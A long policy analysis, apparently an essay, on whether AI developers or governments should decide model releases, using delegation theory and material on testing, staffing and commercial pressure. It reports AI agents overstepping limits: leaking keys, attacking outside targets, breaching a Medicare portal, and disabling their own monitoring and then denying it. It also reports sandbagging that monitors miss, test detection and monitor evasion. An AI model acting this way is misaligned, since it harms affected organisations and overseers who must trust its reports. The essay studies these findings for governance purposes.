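A government that knows nothing has an *s* of 0.083, and testing lowers it. Suppose *s* is 0.02, which means a typical error of about 0.14, and *g* is 0.1. The government's expected loss is then 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03, and the break-even value of *b* is the square root of that, about 0.17. The developer should therefore decide if its bias is 0.1, but not if it is 0.3. If the government knew *x* exactly, *s* would be zero and the less biased side should decide.

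Much of the public argument about AI companies concerns only one of these three quantities. The claim that developers understand their models best is about *s*, and it doesn't settle who should decide if *b* is large. Pointing out that developers profit from release addresses *b*, but that isn't enough to decide the question if officials are poorly informed or have political reasons to want a particular answer. The direction of *g* doesn't matter in this formula, because a government that is always too cautious by 0.1 causes the same loss as one that is always too lax by 0.1.

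Political bias also affects the cap. An ideal cap raises the break-even value of *b* from 0.17 to about 0.20, but only an unbiased government would set it. By the same averaging argument as before, a government that wants every decision to be stricter by *g* than the public interest requires would set the cap at 1 − *b* − 2*g*. Suppose *g* is 0.1 and the government fixes the cap before doing any tests. For a developer with a bias of 0.1, the cap would be 0.7 instead of the ideal 0.9, and the loss would be 0.015, which is worse than the 0.010 with no cap. For a developer with a bias of 0.3, the cap would be 0.5 and the loss 0.069, which is better than the 0.090 with no cap. An overcautious government can therefore do some good by capping a very biased developer, but is likely to do harm by capping a fairly trustworthy one.

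The government acts on behalf of the public, so the theory applies to it too. Laussel and Long (2019), in *Tying the Politicians' Hands*, asked how much freedom a constitution should give future politicians whose preferences nobody knows yet. The best rule in their theory has both a floor and a cap. The permitted range should be narrower when voters are less sure what the politicians will want, and wider when voters are less sure what the world will be like. AI policy involves plenty of both kinds of uncertainty, which have opposite effects on how much freedom the government should have.

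### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss who knows little about a project will usually approve whatever the subordinate proposes if their interests are not too far apart, because a different choice would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the boss has formal authority.

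A government that gained the power to block AI models could still end up relying on developers' judgment, like a boss who has formal authority but knows less than a subordinate. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency make this more likely, because someone responsible for many decisions can't investigate each one properly, and someone who has to decide quickly stops investigating sooner. If a future law turned the 30-day review in the June executive order into a licensing decision, officials might often have to accept the developer's account of its own model.

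The government's power to block a developer's choices can also make the developer investigate less. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a boss and a subordinate, here the government and the developer, each decide how much effort to put into finding out which option is best. If the government will learn enough to impose its own choice 40% of the time, the developer's investigation affects the outcome only the other 60% of the time, so the developer has less reason to investigate. Giving the developer formal authority restores that incentive, but the government loses control. A subordinate with very different interests may also share less information, since the boss could use it to overrule the subordinate. But a boss who already knows the subject very well should keep the decision, because the subordinate's initiative then matters little.

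It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. A developer has to learn a lot about its models to sell them, whoever decides on release. The effect is more plausible for expensive work with no commercial use, such as spending months looking for a dangerous ability that no customer has asked about.

Aghion and Tirole note, however, that closer monitoring makes people behave better when everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement or tax evasion. Checking that a developer ran the tests it promised and reported them honestly resembles this kind of monitoring, but overruling its interpretation of the results does not. Courts treat expert government agencies in a similar way, according to Caputo (2025) in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*. Judges who can't tell whether an agency made the right decision can still check that it gave its reasons and considered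 all the evidence.

Limiting an expert's options can encourage the expert to investigate. Ball and Gao study an expert who has to work to learn *x*. If the expert's bias is small, it is best to forbid the options around the one the expert would choose without investigating, as well as the most extreme ones. For AI, this might mean that a developer that hasn't tested a model thoroughly can't release it with the usual safeguards. It would have to do the tests or accept much stricter limits. This gives the developer a stronger reason to test, but it also rules out the usual safeguards when they are right.

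Dessein finds, in a theoretical model, that a decision-maker who delegates usually does worse by keeping a veto, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A developer that expects a veto has reason to propose whatever officials will accept, even if the evidence supports a different decision.

Aghion and Tirole discuss an intermediate arrangement called contingent delegation, in which the subordinate can act without permission and the boss can stop the project later, but only at a large loss. The boss therefore intervenes only when the stakes are high, and the subordinate keeps most of its incentive to investigate. The suspension of Fable 5 after its release roughly followed this pattern. But a developer keeps its initiative only if it can roughly predict what will provoke an intervention, and the directive to Anthropic gave no specific details of the concern. Contingent delegation also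 works poorly when harm happens before anyone can intervene, or when a model's weights are already public, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Unknown bias and catastrophic losses

Nobody knows *b* for any AI company, or *s* and *g* for any government. Research on commercial and political pressure can suggest whether the biases are large, but it can't place them on a scale from 0 to 1. So a break-even value such as 0.17 is only an illustration, and we can't use it to decide a real case. But any decision still has to weigh the developer's bias against the government's ignorance and bias together.

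The case for a cap holds up better, because setting a reasonable cap doesn't require knowing each developer's bias. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) consider a decision-maker who knows only how likely different biases are. Their agents are AIs rather than AI companies, but the mathematics is the same. As long as no possible bias is too large, the best cap is 1 minus the root-mean-square bias (the square root of the average squared bias). Offering a menu of caps and asking each agent how biased it is would not help, because the most biased agents should get the tightest caps but would pick the loosest.

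Suppose that half of all developers have a bias of 0.1 and half have a bias of 0.3. The best common cap is about 0.78, which gives an average loss of 0.033, compared with 0.050 with no cap and 0.031 with a perfect cap for each developer. The common cap therefore provides most of the benefit, and setting a separate cap for each developer would add little. The common cap is slightly unfair to the less biased developers, whose decisions are a little worse than they would be with no cap (a loss of 0.0108 rather than 0.0100). A government could correct this only with outside evidence about each company, since it can't rely on the companies' own assurances.

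*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises a harder objection. The calculations above assume that all values of *x* are equally likely, but for a new technology nobody knows whether that is true. If the government judges each rule by its worst case, no fixed cap beats leaving the developer free as long as *b* is at most 1/2, because the developer's full bias will always affect the outcome for some value of *x*. Choosing the permitted range by lottery does better, but at a bias of 0.3 it only cuts the worst-case loss from 0.090 to about 0.081. Lotteries over legal limits are also uncommon, as *Random Cap* (2026) acknowledges.

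This objection weakens the case for caps less than it seems to. Under a cap of 1 − *b*, the error is never larger than *b* in either direction, so the worst case is the same as with a free developer. The cap also does better on average if the values are anywhere near equally likely. He and colleagues also find that when the government knows only an upper limit on the bias, the rule designed for that limit is still the best by the worst-case standard.

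Catastrophic losses change the numbers much more. The squared loss counts being too permissive by 0.1 as no worse than being too strict by 0.1, which is hard to accept when the danger is a pathogen. If being too permissive were 20 times as bad as being equally too strict, an ignorant government would choose about 0.18 instead of 0.5, and its expected loss would be 0.22. A free developer with a bias of 0.1 would cause a loss of 0.20, which is only slightly better, and the break-even bias would fall from 0.29 to about 0.11.

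A cap is worth much more in this version. For a developer with a bias of 0.1, the best cap falls from 0.9 to about 0.55, and imposing it reduces the loss from 0.20 to 0.13. A developer with a bias of 0.3 should have no discretion at all. It would cause a loss of 1.8 if left free, about eight times that of a government that knows nothing. The more lopsided the danger, the less bias the public should tolerate in exchange for expertise. This applies mainly to abilities that could cause mass deaths, and much less to everyday decisions such as whether a filter blocks too many harmless coding requests.

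The theory's assumption that the developer knows *x* has favoured the developer throughout. But *x* depends partly on how much danger the public will accept, and the developer has no special knowledge of that. A cap helps because a public authority can set it according to how much risk is acceptable, and leave the developer to use its technical knowledge below it.

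## What developers know and what governments know

In the delegation theory, a government has a stronger claim to make a decision if it can accurately estimate the right choice. A developer usually knows far more about its own model than officials do, but governments know things about attackers and targets that no company knows. Each side can share some of its knowledge with the other, but some important facts are unknown to both.

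### What developers know

Knowing what a model was trained on helps its developer interpret test scores. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, got full marks on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the score may be inflated because Astra's training data may have included some of the flaws. On one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cut-off. Outside testers can do the same if they know the cut-off, but they can't search the training data.

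Developers could show governments their training records, but the records are valuable trade secrets. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose that developers give details of training only to governments but share information about risks, incidents and safeguards more widely, with other developers and independent experts. They admit that the two kinds of information overlap, since a training method can be both a safeguard and a commercial advantage.

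Developers also have models they have not released. These are easy to share in principle, and CAISI has tested some, but in the United States the developer has to agree to share them. Each extra copy of a model also increases the risk of theft.

Evidence from internal use is harder to share. To compare Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's work and had each model redo the last step with simulated tools. A monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. No outsider could have built this test without OpenAI's private code and conversations. OpenAI can publish the counts, but a government would need the underlying records to check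 them.

Records of misuse raise a similar problem with customers' privacy. In September Anthropic reported that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use its model Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News. Even the developer sometimes lacks these records. OpenAI promises some customers that it won't retain their data, so it can't always explain in detail why its monitoring system stopped a conversation.

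Developers also know how their safeguards work. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards, because the details could help attackers. That is a good reason not to publish the details, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a government that can keep them secret. Kolt and colleagues think such information should go to a government body that is secure, technically competent, independent, and able to act on what it learns.

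### What governments know

An intelligence agency may know which hostile groups are trying to use a model and what they want it for. Officials can rarely tell a developer much about this, because the details could reveal how the agency found out. CAISI's agreements partly solve this problem by allowing tests in classified settings, where officials can use secret information without sharing it with the company. Evaluators from across government can take part, and they send feedback through a group of national security experts called the TRAINS Taskforce, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But the developer may then receive a conclusion without the evidence for it, as Anthropic did in June.

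Governments also employ weapons experts. Governments' advantage over developers is probably largest for nuclear weapons, whose design is classified, and smaller for biology, because developers can hire biologists. OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists and surveyed 14 outside experts on the thresholds for its newest biology tests. It still describes most of those thresholds as difficult to set. Government specialists who know why past weapons programmes failed could help set them, though some of what they know is classified too.

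Governments' third advantage is their knowledge of weaknesses in critical systems, such as which power stations run old software. They have good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret. But developers are now gaining this kind of knowledge too. OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a widely used web browser and an operating system, and it found several previously unknown flaws in each. OpenAI told the maintainers and withheld the products' names from the public.

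Finally, a government can compare models from different companies. CAISI has agreements with five developers, so it may see several unreleased models, whereas the companies can't see their competitors'. This helps in deciding whether to delay a release. If three competitors are a month away from the same hacking ability, holding back one model gives defenders about an extra month, but if nobody else is close, it could give them much longer. Officials can't easily explain such a decision to the developer without revealing its competitors' plans.

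A columnist in Semafor's *View* argues that the private sector knows much more about AI safety than the government does, and that the real use of early access is to give the government a head start on what is coming. If so, the reviews may improve the government's own defences more than its judgement about whether a model should be released.

Customers know things that neither developers nor governments do. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, accepts that developers see a model's dangers first, but points out that they don't know a customer's contracts, local regulations or internal approval rules. Wang would let the organisation using the model make the final decision on a particular high-impact action, such as a change to a live computer system. That seems right for everyday business risks, but it doesn't help much with a pathogen, which harms people other than the customer.

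### Levels of access

What a government can learn from a test depends on what the developer lets it see.

| Access | What an evaluator can conclude | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | A particular jailbreak or harmful behaviour exists | What the model could do if its safeguards failed |
| Model without safeguards | Roughly what an attacker could do after a jailbreak or theft | Whether the safeguards work, and whether training inflated the scores |
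| Written reasoning and feedback from safeguards | Why an attack failed, and whether the model suspected a test | What happened in training and internal use |
| Internal documents, records and staff | Whether the company ran its tests properly and reported them honestly | Anything the company never looked for or recorded |

One of OpenAI's biology tests shows why testing the public version isn't enough. The test has 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and experts score 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it refused many questions. If every refusal counts as a correct answer, its score is 90%. Astra's real ability is somewhere in between, and testers can only find out where by using a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI used the higher figure. It also gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, a version trained not to refuse.

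Reading a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, helps testers understand what the model did. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days and to its reasoning for two of those days. It could not read the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with an older model when measuring how often the models suspected they were being tested.

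Four private firms attacked Astra's safeguards through a special interface that showed which stage had blocked a request, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that made Astra help develop attacks, and OpenAI then added defences against them. The search had access to Astra's reasoning and the private rules that the safeguards enforce. This access may not fully explain the difference in results, because OpenAI also used an enormous amount of computing power, and the firms may have tested safeguards that OpenAI had already improved.

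Internal records can show that a test is broken. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test partly because its staff read the transcripts and noticed that some versions of the model had used a label in the test software to work out how many correct answers to expect. An evaluator who saw only the scores would have missed this.

### What government testers have found

NIST's announcement gives no results for the more than 40 evaluations CAISI had completed by May, so outsiders cannot tell how often CAISI found something a developer had missed. In November CAISI was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

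In July 2025, OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. This access helped CAISI understand how the system was built. CAISI later attacked the released version and found new security vulnerabilities, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI's own checks had not caught them before release.

OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. UK AISI could not properly test that version, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word for its safety. That is slightly too strong, since outside testers had also checked it, but OpenAI reported their results. Developers often change safeguards just before release, so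 a government's findings may not apply to the version that is released.

### The review of GPT-6 Astra

After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman told Axios that the Trump administration's review of Astra was voluntary, but added that "we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*).

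OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first suspected Critical ability. By then it had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. The company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch, following a recommendation from its internal Safety Advisory Group. The system card's chapters on Astra include findings from UK AISI and several private evaluators, but none from a US agency. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether US officials agreed that Astra had reached Critical or, more importantly, that its safeguards were good enough.

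UK AISI's results show what a second tester can add. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company built a test to see whether a model given a very hard hacking exercise would attack systems outside it. OpenAI planted two tempting targets in the test's own infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on them in 55% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did.

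UK AISI ran a similar test on Astra with different targets. It simulated a hard hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 attempts, Astra attacked outside targets, for example by inventing identities and trying to slip malicious code into open-source software that other people use. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 attempts. OpenAI had seen no attacks in its own test, but had warned that this did not prove Astra would respect every boundary.

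The evidence is weaker than it looks, because other AI systems simulated all the targets and Astra often considered that they might be fake. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, it might behave well on the real internet. But UK AISI points out that other companies' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. UK AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the results.

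OpenAI also found things that outside testers had not. UK AISI measured whether Astra had abilities that might let it escape monitoring, but did not have time to test whether it could use them while carrying out tasks. OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to secretly sabotage company systems, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the alert that pages the security team. A specialised monitor that saw both the model's reasoning and its actions caught almost every case.

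The developer's knowledge also led to a more cautious finding about hacking. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave Astra more time and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, it broke into a copy of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it broke into the official release. An official with only Irregular's results might reasonably have rated Astra below Critical. OpenAI had better evidence and reported it, even though the higher rating required stronger safeguards.

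### Incidents that governments learned about late

Developers control when governments hear about many accidents. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Until then, it could not investigate the breach or warn anyone affected. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A pre-release review in Washington would not have solved this problem, because the Australian government needed to know what the agent had done.

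OpenAI has since published a list of cases in which its agents misbehaved. It contained 19 cases by 16 October, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The list is useful, but OpenAI chose what to include and disclosed many of the cases months late. On 20 October, OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

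A company may report an incident late because it hasn't noticed it, rather than because it is hiding it. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking tests and found three in which its models had reached the working systems of real organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the earliest was in April. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had left the test systems connected to the internet. Anthropic had the records for about three months before it looked for the problem. A reporting rule would not have helped during that time unless it also required the company to search its records.

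### Tests that models recognise

Even a developer with full access to a model may not know how it will behave, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but concluded that this was not substantial evidence either way, because Astra might behave differently when it doesn't detect a test.

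OpenAI's private records partly answer this. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in under 10% of cases. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is probably the best evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, and no government could have produced it alone. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour partly by reading the models' reasoning, and it found that Astra's reasoning reveals less, so some of the apparent improvement could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

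Reading a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down what matters. UK AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve about half of maths problems that take people 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also followed instructions about how its written reasoning should look in 93% of samples, up from 48%. OpenAI found that Astra could follow an instruction to fill its reasoning with a description of a sunlit desk and still answer an unrelated history question correctly.

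This also threatens capability evaluations, since a model could sandbag, or deliberately do badly on them. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. There is no sign that Astra does this without being told to, but OpenAI concluded that if it tried, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

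The problem has continued since Astra's release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the system card for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They report more signs that the model detects when it is being evaluated, and better evasion of reasoning monitors in some tests. UK AISI found a similar trend across frontier models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are enclosures meant to contain a model, recent models were also better at evading a monitor that saw only their actions. UK AISI thinks no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

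Developers often know the most, but they don't know *x*, the right degree of permissiveness, though the simplest delegation theory assumes they do. Suppose that neither side can tell how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and that this adds 0.05 to the expected loss whoever decides. In the earlier example, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.06 for a developer with a bias of 0.1, and from 0.03 to 0.08 for the government. The developer is still the better choice by 0.02, but its loss is now three-quarters of the government's instead of a third. Shared ignorance is therefore no reason to move the decision to the government, but when a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, it is a reason for whoever decides to be stricter.

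## Staff, computing power and time

A government that knows enough to judge a model also has to do so before the developer wants to release it. Other models are waiting for review, and developers keep changing the ones already reviewed. Whether officials could keep up depends mostly on how many testers they can hire and how long each review takes.

### Budgets and pay

CAISI had about $15 million in the 2026 budget year, a third of it from a temporary loan, according to the think tank IFP. The loan ended with that year, so CAISI will have less money in 2027 unless Congress raises its budget. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the administration asked for $27 million, up from a base of $11 million. The increase would pay for 34 new posts at NIST, which has 93 for all its AI work, including CAISI's. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that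 a House spending ceiling has limited a pending bill to $20 million.

At the end of September, the careers page of CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), listed six teams but no vacancies.

The UK's AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. According to Transformer, it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers and economists, and testing models was only part of their work.

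None of these bodies can match what developers pay. Most of the technical posts in NIST's request pay $143,913 or $169,279. UK AISI adds a technical allowance to civil-service pay, and most of its offers are between £65,000 and £145,000. It advertised its top job at £100,000 to £162,500 (AI Security Institute, *Director AISI*). In December 2025 OpenAI offered $555,000 plus equity for a head of preparedness to lead its work on dangerous capabilities. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026).

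Computing power is a smaller obstacle, because running a finished model costs far less than training one. IFP adds only 8% to staff and overhead costs to cover computing power. That may be too low, because GPT-6 Astra took more than a day to break into a browser, and a government will need tests of similar length to find the same abilities.

### How many reviews fit in a year

OpenAI and Anthropic released at least nine frontier models or major updates in 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Mythos Preview, Fable 5 with its twin Mythos 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. The list is incomplete, so six a year for each company is a reasonable round figure. At that rate, the five developers with CAISI agreements would produce 30 releases a year. Six is probably too high for some of them, but CAISI also has Chinese models to test.

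CAISI apparently took at least 31 days after the release of one of those Chinese models to finish its report on it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days later, but the report includes Z.ai's stock-market value on 17 July.

CAISI relied heavily on automated tests. It gave GLM-5.2 sets of problems in hacking, software, science and maths, tried public jailbreaks, and attempted to hijack the model with instructions hidden in emails and documents. It also repeated two of Z.ai's own tests to check that it was running the model properly. Because anyone can download GLM-5.2, CAISI ran it on rented servers and had no company filters to attack. Testing such filters would be a large part of reviewing a model like Fable 5, so twenty-two days may be too short for a release decision. But nobody was waiting for the result, and a team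 with a deadline might have worked faster.

The report doesn't give the team's size. Suppose a review takes ten people, who work year-round on one model at a time.

| Time spent on each review | Reviews per team per year | Teams needed for 30 reviews | Teams needed for 60 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 days | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| 45 days | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The last column allows for one full repeat review of every model after an update.

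IFP estimates that a technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year including overheads, so a ten-person team would cost $3.5 million. Three teams would cost $10.5 million and eight would cost $28 million, which is slightly more than the administration requested for the whole of CAISI. A rich country can easily afford either. Even the $84 million IFP recommends for a fully equipped CAISI is roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet. Finding the 30 to 80 people would be harder, because each team needs its own specialists in hacking and biology.

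NIST's own plans are far smaller. It expects CAISI to publish four reports on frontier models in 2027 without the extra money, eight with it, and 12 a year from 2029. CAISI also tests models without publishing the results, so its capacity is higher than these figures indicate. But nothing in the request suggests that NIST is preparing to review every release.

The table is also too optimistic, because releases bunch together. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, GLM-5.2 a week later and GPT-5.6 ten days after that. Suppose a reviewer had received these models at the same intervals and each had needed 22 days of work. A single team, taking them in order, would have finished Fable 5 within 22 days of receiving it, GLM-5.2 within 37 and GPT-5.6 within 49. It would have met one of the three deadlines with a 30-day window and two with a 45-day window. Two teams would have met all three with a 30-day window,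 so a second team would have helped more than an extra 15 days.

A reviewer therefore needs spare capacity. Two teams doing 22-day reviews could just about handle 30 models a year, but they would be busy 90% of the time. If models arrived at random, standard queueing theory gives a long-run average wait of about 50 days before a review started. A third team would cut the wait to three or four days. Each team would then have no model to review about 40% of the time. A budget committee might object to that, but the teams could use the time to build new tests.

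### Updates after release

A review can go out of date quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 37 days after the date on CAISI's report. According to SemiAnalysis, it used the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model had improved at hacking and that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the risk. An approval of GLM-5.2 would have been little evidence that GLM-5.3 was safe to release.

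Developers also change safeguards without changing the model, as Anthropic did when it brought Fable 5 back with a new filter. Even a small change can create a weakness in a safeguard that testers checked a month earlier. But if every change needed a new 30-day review, developers would have a reason to delay fixes.

A sensible compromise is to repeat only the tests that an update could affect. If 30 updates a year took a week each, they would add 210 days, a little over half of one team's year. Full 30-day reviews of the same updates would need two and a half teams. The time saved depends on correctly deciding which updates are minor, and the developer knows most about what it changed.

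### When time runs out

A deadline protects developers from a slow reviewer, but its effect depends on what happens when the reviewer misses it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines an OpenAI proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could release the model without penalty. According to MeriTalk, a House bill has a similar fallback and gives the government 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

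Khan objects that such a rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest. It may also be weakest for the models that matter most, since testers take longer over a model with surprising results than a plainly harmless one. A developer also has less reason to answer questions quickly if it can get what it wants by waiting. It could even submit several models at once, though it would risk annoying officials it has to deal with again.

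If a missed deadline bars release instead, the developer has good reason to help the reviewer finish. But then a staff shortage at the agency keeps safe models from the public, and officials can block a model without giving a reason. An official who fears blame for a disaster may prefer an unfinished review to an approval. If a missed deadline allowed release, the same official could let the deadline pass to avoid signing anything. A duty to publish an interim finding at the deadline would make both kinds of evasion harder.

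Khan suggests a time-limited extension as an alternative to automatic permission. There is a strong case for an extension when the possible harm is severe. Suppose that missing a danger is five times as bad as permanently restricting a safe model, and that a two-week delay is a tenth as bad as a permanent restriction. The delay is worthwhile if the extra testing has more than a 2% chance of catching a danger that officials would otherwise miss. Each further extension is harder to justify, because testers will already have found the easier problems. An extension also delays the next review in the queue unless the agency has spare staff.

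### Fewer developers and faster tests

There are only about five frontier developers, few enough, Khan argues, for a government to test their models itself without building an industry of licensed private assessors. The table supports this, since even the most demanding case needs about 80 testers, fewer than UK AISI's technical staff. But the workload depends on the number of models and updates, which could keep growing even if the number of developers doesn't.

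AI can do some of the work of assessing models. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it used an automated system to search for ways to hijack the model, and AI graders to score many of the answers. OpenAI also automated its search for new jailbreaks in Astra. So a small team with good tools might now be able to do what a much larger one did two years ago.

Someone still has to check what a score means. IFP notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it failed because it lacked an ability or because the question was faulty. AI can read those pages too, but the best model for the job may come from the company under review and could share the tested model's blind spots. Developers also use AI to build models faster. If AI halves the work in each review but doubles the number of releases, the total review work stays the same.

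### Borrowed staff and computing power

Governments that can't afford to hire enough experts can bring them in temporarily or work with outside groups. CAISI takes guest researchers and works with nonprofits, and OpenAI's proposal would let company engineers serve in government for a limited time. Khan thinks some movement of staff between companies and government is almost unavoidable, since few people outside the companies have the expertise. He notes that the proposal has no specific safeguards against conflicts of interest, such as a waiting period before an official can return to industry.

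The delegation formula gives a rough idea of the trade-off. In the earlier example, the government had an average squared error of 0.02 and a bias of 0.1, for an expected loss of 0.03. If borrowed experts halve the error to 0.01 but sympathise with their old employers enough to raise the bias to 0.15, the loss becomes 0.01 + 0.0225, or 0.0325, which is slightly worse. These numbers are invented, and if officials had been too cautious, the experts' sympathies might improve decisions. Still, a fairly small shift in loyalty can easily outweigh better knowledge. Keeping experts away from their former employer's models would reduce the problem, but with five developers it would also take some of the best-informed people off each review.

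A reviewer can also come to depend on AI companies for computing power. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This arrangement seems reasonable for a lab that detects biological threats and doesn't approve models, but it would be more worrying at a body with power to block a donor's products. Officials there might hesitate to make an unwelcome decision if they expected the company to let its credits lapse afterward, even if nobody threatened them. A compulsory fee would avoid most of this problem, because the company would owe the money whatever the reviewer decided and the reviewer could buy computing power from anyone.

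Even a well-funded agency would depend on developers to some extent. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on servers it controlled, but it tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the same report through online services. For closed models like these, a reviewer needs the developer to provide the right version and keep it running. A legal right of access would help, as would a rule that pauses the review period whenever the developer causes a delay.

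### The example of UK AISI

UK AISI is the best evidence that a state can hire these specialists despite the pay gap. Its testing team was the largest of any government-backed AI body in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). CAISI seems to struggle more with the number of its staff than with their quality. Transformer reports that many people rate CAISI's technical talent among the strongest in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on aligning models.

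UK AISI's record is less encouraging about the number of models a government can test. The institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the time its parent department, DSIT, published its accounts for the year to March 2026. That is roughly a dozen a year since it began in late 2023, well short of 30 a year, though its staff grew and also did other research. It did not have to reach a verdict on each model by a legal deadline. In October the Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute, which could pay for many more testers if enough qualified people will accept a civil-service salary.

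## How commercial pressure affects developers' judgements

Even a government with enough testers to review every model might do better to leave some decisions to developers, depending partly on how biased developers' decisions are. Nobody can measure this bias directly, but its causes are fairly clear, and developers have now made enough difficult decisions to give some idea of how they behave under pressure.

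### Why developers lean towards release

A developer spends heavily on training a model and earns most of that money back only when customers can use it. If the model later helps someone attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on patients. The developer may lose customers and face lawsuits, but it can't lose more than it owns.

In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

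Developers have more to lose by delaying a release when rivals are close behind. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading US companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months. A developer with a three-month lead would lose about half of it by waiting six weeks.

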